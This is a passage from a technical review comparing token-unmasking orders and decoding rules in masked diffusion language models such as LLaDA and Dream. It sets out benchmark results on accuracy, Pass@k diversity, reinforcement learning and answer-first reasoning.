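| Random | 20.0 / 18.5 | 13.5 / 8.5 | 41.5 / 64.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Right to left | 26.6 / 37.5 | 6.5 / 12.5 | 63.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Left to right | 50.5 / 18.5 | 21.5 / 33.5 | 63.5 / 60.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Top probability | 60.0 / 39.5 | 21.5 / 23.0 | 63.5 / 78.5 | 10.5 / 21.0 |
| Top-two margin | 60.5 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 17.0 | 65.5 / 76.5 | 11.0 / 11.0 |
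| Gt-Prob | 63.0 / 60.5 | 36.7 / 33.5 | 50.5 / 70.5 | 98.7 / 99.0 |
| Gt-Margin | **84.5** / **85.5** | **41.5** / **42.5** | **84.0** / **83.5** | **99.5** / **99.5** |

On MATH, left-to-right decoding tied with top-probability selection in LLaDA and beat it by 10.5 points in Dream. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that confidence rules outperform fixed orders.

On GSM8K, Gt-Margin beat the best ordinary rule by 24 points with LLaDA and 46 points with Dream. However, the ordinary rules did unusually badly in this experiment. Dream solved 18.5 per cent of the problems from left to right, compared with 75.0 per cent in Horvitz and colleagues' test. LLaDA solved 20.0 per cent in random order, although its developers had measured 72.0 per cent with the instruction-tuned version. The fine-tuning or the prompt format may have made these networks more sensitive to order.

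Besides choosing an order, the oracle uses the correct answer to decide when to commit a token. If the network's most likely token is correct at one or more masked positions, Gt-Margin fills one of them, so it never commits a wrong token while a correct one is available. In a StrategyQA problem, the network's prediction for the answer may switch between "true" and "false" as the reasoning fills in. The oracle can leave the answer masked until the prediction happens to be right, which no rule without access to the correct answer could copy.

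For these reasons, the oracle's gain probably overstates what a better order could achieve in practice, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Gt-Margin looks only one step ahead and scores every token against one reference solution, so another order might lead to a correct solution in different words.

### A planner that imitates the oracle

*Where-to-Unmask* also reports an attempt to learn the oracle's order. The method works as follows:

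1. Run Gt-Margin on the training problems and record the order in which it fills the positions.
2. Train a second network, the planner, to rank masked positions in that order. It reads the question, the partly filled answer, and a copy of that answer with the first network's best guesses in place of the masks.
3. On new problems, let the planner choose the positions for the first half of the steps and the top-two margin rule for the rest.

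The switch halfway follows from another test, in which using the oracle for only the first half of the run was enough to get nearly its full accuracy. With LLaDA, the planner kept part of the oracle's gain on three of the four tasks:

| | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin | 60.5 | 18.0 | 65.5 | 11.0 |
| Planner | 70.5 | 28.5 | 68.5 | 8.5 |
| Gt-Margin oracle | 84.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
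| Share of the oracle's gain kept | 42% | 45% | 16% | none |

On MATH, left-to-right decoding is a stronger baseline than the margin rule, with an accuracy of 21.5 per cent. The planner achieved 35 per cent of the oracle's gain over that baseline. Changes to the method lowered the planner's accuracy on GSM8K, to 63.5 per cent when it chose every position and to 62.5 per cent when it didn't see the first network's guesses.

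The planner is a fine-tuned copy of LLaDA, so it adds a second large network to each step of the first half. It was trained on correct solutions, so it may work partly by detecting wrong predictions. A useful control would be to apply the same extra training and computation to the network that predicts the tokens.

### Small policies and their inputs

In *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026) trained much smaller policies, which are networks that choose which positions to unmask, with 0.3 to 0.9 million parameters. Earlier learned policies had differed in size, inputs and training labels at once. To compare inputs, Sakurai and colleagues kept LLaDA frozen and used the same policy architecture, labels and training schedule throughout.

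A policy gives each mask in the current block a score, and the program commits every token whose score passes a threshold. At the strictest threshold tested, it commits almost exactly one token per step, which makes the effect of order visible. These are LLaDA's accuracies at that setting, with 256 masks in blocks of 32:

| How positions are chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
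| Plain confidence, no policy | 78.0 | 38.8 | **45.1** | 52.9 |
| Policy reading confidence | 78.1 | 37.6 | 42.7 | 53.3 |
| Policy reading hidden states | 77.5 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 51.0 |
| Policy reading confidence and top-two margin | 77.9 | **40.0** | 43.9 | 52.9 |
| Policy reading confidence and hidden states | **78.5** | 37.2 | 43.3 | **53.7** |

The policy that read only hidden states, the network's internal vectors for each position, did worst on every task. Hidden states contain much more information than a single probability, but Sakurai and colleagues suggest that such a small policy struggles to use so many dimensions by itself.

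The final policy, which uses both confidence and hidden states, was no more accurate overall than ordering tokens by confidence alone. Across the four benchmarks, each tested with LLaDA and Dream, it scored higher in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four, and the average difference was close to zero.

This is less surprising because the policy was trained on successful runs of an ordinary confidence rule, with labels showing which tokens the program could have committed sooner without departing from the original run. The policy was designed to speed up generation. To reach 98 per cent of the reference accuracy on GSM8K, it needed 42.1 network evaluations per answer, compared with 65.6 for a plain confidence threshold, a ratio of 1.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 2.10). On HumanEval, at 95 per cent of the reference accuracy, the plain threshold needed fewer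 evaluations than the policy, though the confidence interval is consistent with no difference.

The labels also show that a correct token isn't always safe to commit early. In the reference runs, 28.7 per cent of the masked predictions that already matched the final text would have diverted the run from its original path if committed immediately. Even at one token per step, training on all matching predictions instead of only the safe ones lowered the HumanEval score from 43.3 to 39.0 per cent but raised the MATH-500 score from 37.2 to 39.8 per cent.

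### Learning the order during training

All these methods choose an order for an already trained network. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) introduces LoMDM, which learns an order and its token predictions together from scratch.

LoMDM masks each position i with its own probability, t raised to a learned power aᵢ, instead of using one masking rate t for the whole text. A position with a higher power is more likely to be visible at a given t, so the model tends to fill it earlier during generation. At t = 0.5, for example, a position with a power of 1 is visible half the time, while one with a power of 0.4 is visible only 24 per cent of the time.

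During training, one small network sets these powers from the complete text. A second small network learns to predict the resulting order from partly masked text, so that it can choose positions during generation. The loss combines token prediction errors, weighted towards positions early in the order, with a penalty for disagreement between the two networks. The learned order therefore tends to start with tokens that the model can predict well.

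On web text, LoMDM's perplexity was at most 20.4, compared with 23.2 for MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model, and 17.5 for an autoregressive model. LoMDM matched MDLM's final result after 18 per cent as many training steps. This supports the view that any-order training performs worse partly because it trains the model on orders that suit language poorly.

However, this result doesn't show that a better order would help LLaDA solve more problems. Learning the order changed which masked texts the network saw in training, and therefore its weights. The models were also much smaller than LLaDA and were tested on how well they predicted text, not on whether they answered questions correctly.

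In one of the experiments, Hong and colleagues kept the weights fixed and switched off LoMDM's learned order during generation. They scored the output with another language model, GPT-2 Large. With 1,024 steps for 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 38.9 to 44.4, which is worse than MDLM's 42.6. LoMDM's advantage thus depended on generating in the order it had learned. But perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so repetitive text can also score well.

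LoMDM learned an order that tends to generate grammatical words early. Articles and prepositions made up 33 per cent of new tokens in the first 16 of 128 steps and 17 per cent in the last 16, while nouns and verbs rose from 40 to 57 per cent. Hong and colleagues think this order may suit text generated without a prompt, but leave open which order is best for answering questions.

### Gains by type of task

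The next table lists the current results of confidence rules separately from the possible gains from a better order. All figures are differences in percentage points, and LLaDA's comes first where both models were tested. "Best ordinary rule" means the best of the random, fixed and confidence-based orders in *Where-to-Unmask*.

| Task | Confidence in blocks of 32, over left to right | Planner, over best ordinary rule (LLaDA only) | Oracle, over best ordinary rule |
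|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | +2.1 / +0.8 | +10.0 | +24.0 / +46.0 |
| Competition mathematics | +3.0 / −1.0 | +7.0 | +20.0 / +9.0 |
| Code | 0 / −5.5 | – | – |
| Yes-or-no questions | – | +3.0 | +18.5 / +5.0 |
| Sudoku | +11.5 / +44.0 | −2.5 | +88.5 / +78.5 |

The first column comes from Horvitz and colleagues, who used different networks and prompts, so the columns can't be added. In mathematics and code, current confidence rules are at best slightly more accurate than left-to-right decoding, and sometimes less accurate. The planner's results are the best evidence that a better order could help in mathematics, because the planner doesn't use the answer. These experiments include no comparable oracle or planner result for code, so the small differences there don't establish that order is unimportant.

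### Settings that can reverse a comparison

Block size alone can change which decoding rule is more accurate. On GSM8K with Dream, confidence-based decoding was 0.8 points ahead of left-to-right decoding with blocks of 32 tokens and 17.3 points behind with blocks of 64.

The number of masks in the row also affects accuracy. LLaDA's developers found little difference on GSM8K between 256 and 1,024 masks, but shorter rows can cut off the reasoning. Using plain confidence in blocks of 32, Sakurai and colleagues measured 73.0 per cent with 128 masks, 78.0 with 256 and 82.2 with 512, although the 512-mask runs also used a rule that ended the answer after the first end-of-text token. On MATH-500, their learned policy, trained only with 256 masks, was 0.2 points ahead of plain confidence with 128 masks and 2.4 points behind with 512.

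A short row may especially hurt left-to-right decoding, because it reaches the final answer last. In Horvitz and colleagues' test, LLaDA's left-to-right answers to GSM8K problems averaged 115 tokens in a row of 128, so some probably reached the limit before finishing.

The handling of end-of-text tokens may help explain the largest disagreement between the studies. On GSM8K with LLaDA, confidence-based decoding without blocks scored 22.5 points lower than left-to-right decoding in Horvitz and colleagues' test, but about 10 points higher in *Where-to-Unmask*. *Where-to-Unmask* fine-tuned the network on complete solutions in a fixed format, which may have made it less likely to end its answers early. Other possible causes are the prompt, the confidence measure and the row length, which *Where-to-Unmask* gives as 256 in one place and 128 in another.

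The prompt can affect accuracy more than the generation order does. The instruction-tuned LLaDA solved about 15 per cent of HumanEval problems when Horvitz and colleagues tested it and 45 per cent when Sakurai and colleagues did. Both tests used 128 masks and blocks of 32, but Sakurai and colleagues started the answer with part of a code block. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Horvitz and colleagues raised LLaDA's accuracy from 76.6 to 79.4 per cent by placing the words "The answer is" near the end of the row of masks before generation began. This gain was larger than the one from switching from left-to-right to confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32.

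Above temperature zero, the filtering in low-confidence remasking could put left-to-right decoding at a disadvantage even if the order made no difference. Greedy decoding avoids this, but it gives only one answer per problem for each rule, so it can't show whether a rule that does well on a single attempt also produces more correct solutions over many attempts.

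## Variety across repeated samples when only the order is changed

Suppose one decoding rule always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second rule solves every problem half of the time. With one attempt, both score 50 per cent. With eight attempts, the first rule still scores 50 per cent and the second scores 99.6. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, captures this difference. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the r correct ones and compute

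Pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four answers is correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The measure matters for reinforcement learning in particular, because training can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces.

### The flexibility trap

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, compared free order with left-to-right decoding in LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA. Each answer had 256 tokens, filled one per step at a temperature of 0.6. "Free order" meant low-confidence remasking within blocks of 32. With one attempt, free order was competitive and often better, but it gained less from further attempts. These are LLaDA's scores in per cent, with Pass@1 first and Pass@128 second:

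| Order | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | **78.6** / 97.0 | **30.4** / 71.4 | **40.5** / 67.1 | **40.7** / 67.1 |
| Left to right | 78.0 / **99.0** | 27.9 / **75.6** | 34.5 / **83.0** | 34.9 / **78.7** |
| Random | 43.3 / 97.5 | 14.1 / 70.6 | 12.4 / 64.9 | 15.0 / 71.8 |

To check whether free order reaches solutions that left-to-right decoding misses, Ni and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Thirty-five problems (21.3 per cent) were solved only with left-to-right decoding, and one (0.6 per cent) only with free order.

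Longer blocks give the model more freedom to choose the generation order. On HumanEval, Pass@8, Pass@32 and Pass@128 all fell steadily as the block length increased from one, which is left-to-right decoding. Left-to-right decoding did best at a temperature of about 0.6, and free order did best at a higher temperature. With each at its best temperature, left-to-right decoding still led when the number of attempts was large.

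### Entropy at branching words

Ni and colleagues attribute the result to the words that free order postpones. On MATH-500, these were often connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Earlier research on autoregressive models had found that such words tend to have high entropy and to steer the reasoning that follows, so the literature calls them forks.

In left-to-right decoding, the model must choose a connective before it generates the words that follow, while several continuations are still open. With a confidence rule, it can skip the connective, fill in easier words after it, and return once those words largely determine which connective fits. Ni and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's prediction when it filled each connective and found it much lower in free order than in left-to-right order, an effect they call entropy degradation. The average entropy over all tokens,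 however, was about the same in both orders.

### JustGRPO

If left-to-right order finds more solutions, it may also be better for reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, scores them, and adjusts the network so that answers scoring above the group average become more likely. A group in which every answer gets the same score provides no training signal.

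GRPO requires the probability of each sampled answer. If tokens can be generated in any order, computing this exactly would require summing over a vast number of orders, so most methods for diffusion models approximate it. JustGRPO generates the training answers from left to right, so the probability is just the product of the token probabilities. The model keeps its bidirectional attention and can fill in tokens in any order again after training.

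With 256-token answers, LLaDA trained with JustGRPO scored 89.1 per cent on GSM8K, 45.1 on MATH-500, 49.4 on HumanEval and 52.4 on MBPP. Ni and colleagues compared three other methods under matching settings, and the best reached 86.9 on GSM8K and 41.8 on MATH-500. These scores come from greedy low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32 tokens, so the benefit of left-to-right training carried over to another generation order.

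Exact probabilities could explain the advantage just as well as better exploration could. A version that used a single fixed random order also had exact probabilities, but it reached only 82.2 per cent on GSM8K, up from 78.6 before training. Exact probabilities are therefore not enough on their own, but random order is a weak comparison because the model often has to fill a position before there is any useful text nearby.

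### How low-confidence remasking removes variety

Jeon and colleagues agree that low-confidence remasking reduces variety, but they attribute most of the loss to its filter. The method draws a token at every mask, then keeps only the most probable of them. Top-probability position selection has no such filter.

A simple model shows how strong the filter can be. Suppose that m masked positions are independent and share the same distribution, in which the likeliest token has probability c. Low-confidence remasking commits some other token only if none of the m draws is the likeliest one. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − c, so

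P(a token other than the likeliest) = (1 − c)^m

With c = 0.1 and m = 128, this is 0.9^128, or about one in 720,000. Top-probability selection commits such a token 90 per cent of the time, which exactly matches its probability under the distribution.

The filter weakens as the row fills up, because fewer draws compete. Summing (1 − c)^m over all 128 steps gives an average of nine tokens that are not the likeliest choice, or 7 per cent of the text. The sum cannot exceed (1 − c)/c, which is also nine, so a longer row would contain hardly any more such tokens.

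Low-confidence remasking can also reduce variety among whole answers. Suppose there are ten possible answers of 128 tokens, and the likeliest has probability 0.2. No two answers share a token at any position, so the first committed token determines which answer appears. The other nine together should appear 80 per cent of the time, but low-confidence remasking produces one of them with probability 0.8^128, or about four in ten trillion.

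Positions in real text are neither independent nor identical, so Jeon and colleagues also counted what LLaDA commits on GSM8K. At temperature 1.2, these percentages of the committed tokens were not the likeliest at their position:

| Setting | Low-confidence remasking | Top-probability selection |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, one block | 0.7 | 37.6 |
| 256 tokens, blocks of 32 | 1.1 | 36.2 |

Low-confidence remasking drew many unlikely tokens, and more at higher temperatures, but it discarded nearly all of them. Most of the few it kept were drawn when only two or three masks remained in a block.

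The rule is therefore close to greedy decoding at any temperature. This would explain both parts of the flexibility trap, since nearly greedy answers are usually better individually but similar to one another. It also weakens the temperature comparison by Ni and colleagues, because raising the temperature does little to undo the filter.

Repeated answers still differ under low-confidence remasking. At temperature 0.6, two answers to the same GSM8K problem had different tokens at 51 per cent of positions on average. Sampling unlikely tokens changes which position the model fills at each step, and a different order gives later predictions a different context. Pairs of answers whose orders differed more also differed more in their text, with a correlation of 0.94.

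### Removing the filter

If the filter causes the loss, a rule that keeps the confident-first order but drops the filter should recover Pass@k. Jeon and colleagues tested this on LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, using the same four benchmarks, temperature and block length as Ni and colleagues and drawing 64 answers per problem. Low-confidence remasking again fell well behind left-to-right decoding as attempts increased, while top-probability selection performed about as well as left-to-right.

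They also cite an experiment that isolates the filter's effect more directly. Zeyang Zhang and colleagues used low-confidence remasking to choose the position but then drew a new token there, which restored most of the variety in short word sequences.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, provide further support, although they explain the loss differently. They ran LLaDA at temperature 0.5 with one token per step. Their entropy rule also fills the most certain positions first but has no filter. These are its results in per cent, with Pass@1 first and Pass@16 second:

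| Rule | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | **34.9** / 46.5 | **41.0** / 57.3 | **48.4** / 64.5 |
| Lowest entropy | 29.4 / 60.6 | 38.7 / **67.0** | 44.4 / **75.1** |
| Random | 25.1 / **63.0** | 19.6 / 54.9 | 27.9 / 68.5 |

The entropy rule gained 10 to 14 points with 16 attempts and lost 2 to 6 points with one. The table has no left-to-right row, so it can't show whether the entropy rule closed the whole gap with left-to-right generation.

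Ni and colleagues had also tried entropy and margin rules on HumanEval. At 128 attempts, both did better than low-confidence remasking but worse than left-to-right decoding. The entropy rule came closest, and its per-problem accuracy had a correlation of 0.970 with that of left-to-right decoding. These results are consistent with Jeon and colleagues' view that the choice of rule matters a great deal, but they don't rule out a further effect of order.

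### Postponed words without the filter

Jeon and colleagues' results refute the claim that filling the most certain positions first is enough to cause the loss of variety. But top-probability selection also ranks positions by certainty, so it should still fill a connective position late if the model is split between "Since" and "Thus". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can postpone uncertain positions, but they don't report when it fills connectives or how much entropy remains at those positions.

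The entropy probably still falls, because the network's prediction depends on which tokens are visible, not on the rule that placed them. The best evidence comes from *A Tale of Two Temperatures* by Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026). They generated answers to 100 prompts per dataset from left to right and treated the 1 per cent of positions with the highest entropy as possible forks. For each fork, they restored the text to its left, let low-confidence remasking fill in the rest, and tracked the entropy at the fork until that position was filled. The entropy almost always declined, at a roughly steady rate per token revealed.

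Many of these forks did affect the outcome. When Olausson and colleagues tried each of the five most likely tokens at a fork and completed each answer greedily, 44 per cent of the forks on GSM8K and 79 per cent on MATH-500 led to at least two different results.

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in variety under WINO, a decoding rule that can reopen committed tokens. WINO reopened about 4 per cent of positions in LLaDA. On MATH-500, the average entropy at these positions was 1.15 when the model first filled them and 0.43 when it last filled them. The second figure is lower than the entropy at an average position. The paper links this lower entropy to WINO's reduced variety.

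However, a fall in entropy at one word doesn't by itself reduce the variety of whole answers. If two masked words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", whichever word is generated first has 1 bit of entropy, and the other is then certain. Both orders produce each city half of the time, so generating the second word first only moves the choice to that word. Ni and colleagues measured similar average entropy in both orders, which is compatible with such a shift.

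Postponement reduces variety only if something goes wrong at the positions filled first. One possible cause is the filter. If the odds in the example were 60 to 40, low-confidence remasking would produce the less likely city only when both draws favoured it, or 16 per cent of the time. Another is that the network's prediction for the second word is overconfident before the first word is filled in. A third is a temperature below one, which can make the order matter because it sharpens each prediction separately. Top-probability selection removes only the filter, and the recovery in Pass@k under this method suggests that the filter had the largest effect of the three in LLaDA.

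### A model of forks and a temperature for positions

Olausson and colleagues had developed the fork explanation into a mathematical model before Jeon and colleagues published their reply. In the model, a token is a fork if it nearly determines the outcome of the answer, and the outcome nearly determines the token. Writing ε and δ for the uncertainty left in each direction,

H(fork) − ε ≤ H(outcome) ≤ H(fork) + δ

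The model adds "anchors", tokens that the network always predicts more confidently than the fork. Each anchor revealed before the fork lowers the fork's entropy by a fixed amount. A deterministic confident-first rule reveals every anchor before the fork, so it leaves the fork with the least possible entropy. Left-to-right decoding leaves the fork with more entropy whenever at least one anchor is to its right.

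To conclude that outcomes become more varied, the proof also requires the gain in entropy at the moment of filling to exceed ε + δ plus a correction. The correction accounts for the difference between this entropy and how much the fork varies across complete answers. In the city example, it cancels the whole gain because the outcomes are equally varied in both orders.

The model suggests that any rule that sometimes fills a fork before its anchors should help, not only left-to-right decoding. Olausson and colleagues therefore introduced a position temperature. Their method draws a token at every mask, as low-confidence remasking does, but then picks among the draws at random, with a probability proportional to

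(probability of the drawn token)^(1/T_pos)

As T_pos approaches zero, the method becomes low-confidence remasking, and at very high values it becomes random order. These are LLaDA's Pass@1 and Pass@64 at a token temperature of 0.8, in per cent:

| Rule | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | **34.1** / 73.4 | **41.8** / 70.7 | **39.1** / 67.4 |
| Position temperature of 1 | 28.4 / 75.2 | 25.9 / 76.2 | 28.7 / 76.6 |
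| Left to right | 29.6 / **77.0** | 26.8 / **76.8** | 30.3 / **76.8** |

The position temperature recovered nearly all of left-to-right decoding's advantage at 64 attempts, and it lost about as much accuracy at one attempt. The 95 per cent confidence intervals at 64 attempts are wide, at about ±4 points on MATH-500 and MBPP and ±7 on HumanEval. In Dream, low-confidence remasking scored 81.8 per cent on MATH-500, against 81.4 for left-to-right decoding. The method left a larger gap in two models that had received less diffusion training after conversion from autoregressive models.

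This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the position temperature both changes the order and weakens the filter. In the example with 128 equal positions and c = 0.1, suppose 19 other tokens share the remaining probability equally. A position temperature of 1 then raises the chance of committing one of these 19 from one in 720,000 to about 81 per cent, even though no position is a fork.

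### A limit on entropy under confidence rules

Fang and colleagues instead derive a limit on how varied the output of a confidence rule can be. They assume that the program commits a token only where the likeliest one has a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a text of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, the total entropy is then at most

L · [ −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + δ log(V − 1) ]

With V = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit corresponds to fewer than 2.1 equally likely choices per token.

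The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that a confident-first order loses variety compared with left-to-right order. As Jeon and colleagues point out, the bound describes a rule that picks a position and then samples there, which is not how low-confidence remasking works. With such a rule, a network with exact predictions produces the same total entropy in every order at temperature one. If a text has more entropy than the bound allows, then at some step no position is certain enough, and the program must commit an uncertain token anyway.

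Fang and colleagues' remedy changes how the program picks tokens and leaves the order the same. Before committing a token, the program checks how certain the remaining positions would become, and it favours tokens that leave promising continuations. On LLaDA, this raised Pass@16 on MATH-500 to 70.0 per cent. Both this score and its Pass@1 were higher than those of the other rules they tested.

### Starting at the most uncertain position

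Matching the performance of left-to-right decoding isn't enough to make free order useful. Jeon and colleagues tried to surpass it with entropy-guided initialisation, which changes only the first step. The method samples the first token at the position with the highest entropy, using a temperature of 0.9, then continues with top-probability selection at 0.6.

This improved Pass@k over both top-probability selection and left-to-right decoding, most clearly on GSM8K and HumanEval. Among the HumanEval problems that greedy decoding failed to solve, 64 attempts solved 69.7 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for left-to-right decoding. On GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement, the figures were 94.0 and 93.0 per cent.

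The higher temperature in the first step doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because the same increase barely helped left-to-right decoding. But left-to-right decoding always starts just after the prompt, where the next token may already be fairly predictable. A stricter control would start top-probability selection at a random position, also with a temperature of 0.9, to test whether the benefit comes from starting at an uncertain position or from starting at any unusual one.

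Jeon and colleagues then used the method to generate training answers for three reinforcement learning methods, with equal computing budgets. The table gives the accuracy after training in per cent, with left-to-right training answers first and entropy-guided ones second:

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 82.11 / **84.08** | 37.8 / **39.6** | 38.4 / **40.2** | 42.8 / **43.4** |
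| JustGRPO | 81.05 / **83.17** | 36.8 / **38.2** | 37.8 / **39.0** | 44.0 / **44.6** |
| d2 | 81.73 / **85.29** | 37.2 / **38.8** | 37.2 / **38.4** | 43.6 / **44.2** |

The entropy-guided version scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but most of the margins are small, and on HumanEval they amount to two or three problems. Each score is the best of ten checkpoints on the test set. JustGRPO scores lower here than in its original paper partly because Jeon and colleagues trained small added adapters instead of all the weights. Its entropy-guided version is also not exact, since it computes left-to-right probabilities for answers generated in another order. The comparison omits plain top-probability selection, so the first step's contribution is unknown.

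### Order at the uncertain steps

Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth (2026), in *Fork-dLLM*, found evidence that order still matters at some steps. They started from Fast-dLLM, which commits the sampled tokens whose confidence passes a threshold or, as a fallback when none passes, the most probable one. On HumanEval, these fallback steps accounted for about an eighth of LLaDA's tokens but nearly half of the total entropy.

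At any threshold above 0.5, only the most likely token at a position can pass, so any other token can be chosen only by the fallback. Fork-dLLM changes only the fallback, so that it fills the leftmost mask with the token sampled there. These tokens are often connectives such as "Since", "First" and "Thus". Fork-dLLM matched the Pass@k of left-to-right decoding with one-third to one-half as many network evaluations.

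Like the position temperature, this change affects both the order and the filter. The more informative test replaced the leftmost mask with either the highest-entropy mask or a random one, neither of which restores the filter. Both did worse on HumanEval than the leftmost mask for the same amount of computation. Choosing the highest-entropy mask fills the most uncertain position first, so dealing with uncertainty early can't be the whole benefit of left-to-right order. The text already in place on the left probably helps too. Starting from one uncertain position may be useful, as in entropy-guided initialisation, but repeatedly jumping to the least certain position is harmful.

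Frković and colleagues also found that plain Fast-dLLM came close to left-to-right decoding once they had tuned its threshold to 0.7 and its temperature to 1.2. Fast-dLLM retains the filter in its fallback, so the filter doesn't always cause a large loss. This may be because Fast-dLLM commits the easy tokens in groups, which leaves fewer draws to compete at a fallback step.

The difference between the two fallbacks was much larger in reinforcement learning. With the same threshold and temperature, training on answers from Fast-dLLM collapsed after about 220 steps, while training on answers from Fork-dLLM remained stable. Frković and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changes the network's confidence, which changes the order whenever the ordering rule depends on confidence, but they haven't established the cause.

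Even where left-to-right order produces better training answers, the extra compute it needs can cancel the advantage. Olausson and colleagues trained LLaDA for 72 hours with each of several decoding rules. Parallel decoding with a position temperature completed about twice as many training steps as left-to-right decoding and led to equal or better accuracy. ForkGRPO, the training method from Fork-dLLM, reached about the same peak accuracy on GSM8K as the released JustGRPO model, using 48 GPU-hours of training where JustGRPO used 384.

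## Tests of planning: answers before reasoning, and puzzles

For the purpose of testing, a model plans if it fixes a part that comes later in the finished text before a part that comes earlier, and if the later part then shapes the earlier one. For example, a model might write "the total is 42" at the end of a text before it writes the calculation that leads there. An experimenter can check the order from a log of the run, but to check the influence, they have to change the 42 and see whether the calculation changes too.

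"Settle" can mean that the program has committed the answer, or that the network already predicts it while the position is still masked. These can happen at very different steps.

### Asking for the answer before the reasoning

Language models usually solve more problems when they write their reasoning before the answer. Some formats require the answer first, such as a report that opens with its conclusion. An autoregressive model then has to write the answer before the reasoning. A masked diffusion model could leave the answer masked, write the reasoning below it, and fill in the answer last.

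In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They gave each problem twice to Dream, the instruction-tuned LLaDA and the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B, with one prompt asking for the reasoning first and the other asking for the answer first. Dream and LLaDA each started from a row of 256 masks and filled in one token per step, using low-confidence remasking without blocks. Yu and colleagues call a model's ability to stay accurate under both prompts "order robustness".

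On GSM8K, LLaDA reached about 55 per cent with either prompt, while Qwen reached about 23 per cent when it had to answer first. Dream lost more accuracy than LLaDA but less than Qwen. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited some sensitivity to order from its autoregressive weights, although the two diffusion models also differ in their training data.

The results of Horvitz and colleagues make LLaDA's stability seem less impressive. In their test, the model scored far lower on GSM8K when it generated text without blocks and, on average, reached its answer long before it had written most of the reasoning. If LLaDA also answered early in Yu and colleagues' test, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first, moving the answer to the front would have lowered its score only slightly.

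### ReasonOrderQA

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ReasonOrderQA, to separate finding information from calculating with it. Each of its 1,000 problems hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model must find the numbers, put them into a formula, and give its output in three labelled parts: the retrieved numbers, the reasoning and the answer. The answer-first prompt reverses this order.

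These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and decoding rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, top-two margin | 74.7 | **60.0** | 14.7 |
| LLaDA, low-confidence remasking | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | **5.9** |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1 | 51.1 | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | **91.8** | 29.4 | 62.4 |

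When Qwen has to answer before reasoning, it loses 68 per cent of its score and drops from by far the best model to by far the worst. LLaDA with low-confidence remasking loses only 17 per cent, though this is more than the maximum of 14 per cent given in the paper's abstract.

The left-to-right row separates the effect of order from the effect of the model. Under the answer-first prompt, left-to-right decoding makes LLaDA commit the answer before the reasoning, just as Qwen must, but LLaDA still scores 47.2 per cent. LLaDA leads Qwen by 27.9 points with low-confidence remasking and by 17.8 points with left-to-right decoding, so only 10.1 points of the lead depend on the decoding rule.

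Low-confidence remasking beats left-to-right decoding by 10.1 points with the answer-first prompt, but it already leads by 5.0 points when the reasoning comes first. The difference of about five points is a better estimate of what the freedom to postpone the answer contributes than the full 10.1 points.

Training may explain part of the rest. LLaDA's training often masks most of a response, so the network is trained to predict answers while the reasoning is hidden. An autoregressive model trained on solutions that end with the answer rarely has to predict an answer without the reasoning in its context.

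### When LLaDA commits the answer

Yu and colleagues attribute order robustness to differences in difficulty between tokens. The network assigns higher confidence to easy tokens, so a confidence rule fills in the simple reasoning steps first and a hard answer later. To test this, they divided ReasonOrderQA into four levels, D1 to D4, with increasingly complex formulas and generally larger numbers.

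The next table gives the average step, out of 256, at which the program had committed the whole answer under the answer-first prompt, and the step at which LLaDA's predictions for the retrieval part became reliable. To measure reliability, Yu and colleagues read the network's best guess at every position, including those still masked, and compared the numbers in the retrieval part with the correct ones. They counted the predictions as reliable once the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra numbers, reached 0.95. Retrieval steps and accuracy are for low-confidence remasking.

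| Level | Formula | Share of problems | Answer committed, low-confidence remasking | Answer committed, left to right | Retrieval reliable | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 24% | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87 | 99% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 39% | 12.8 | 10.1 | 49 | about 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 26% | 63.1 | 11.9 | 63 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | 203.1 | 13.4 | 20 | 1% |

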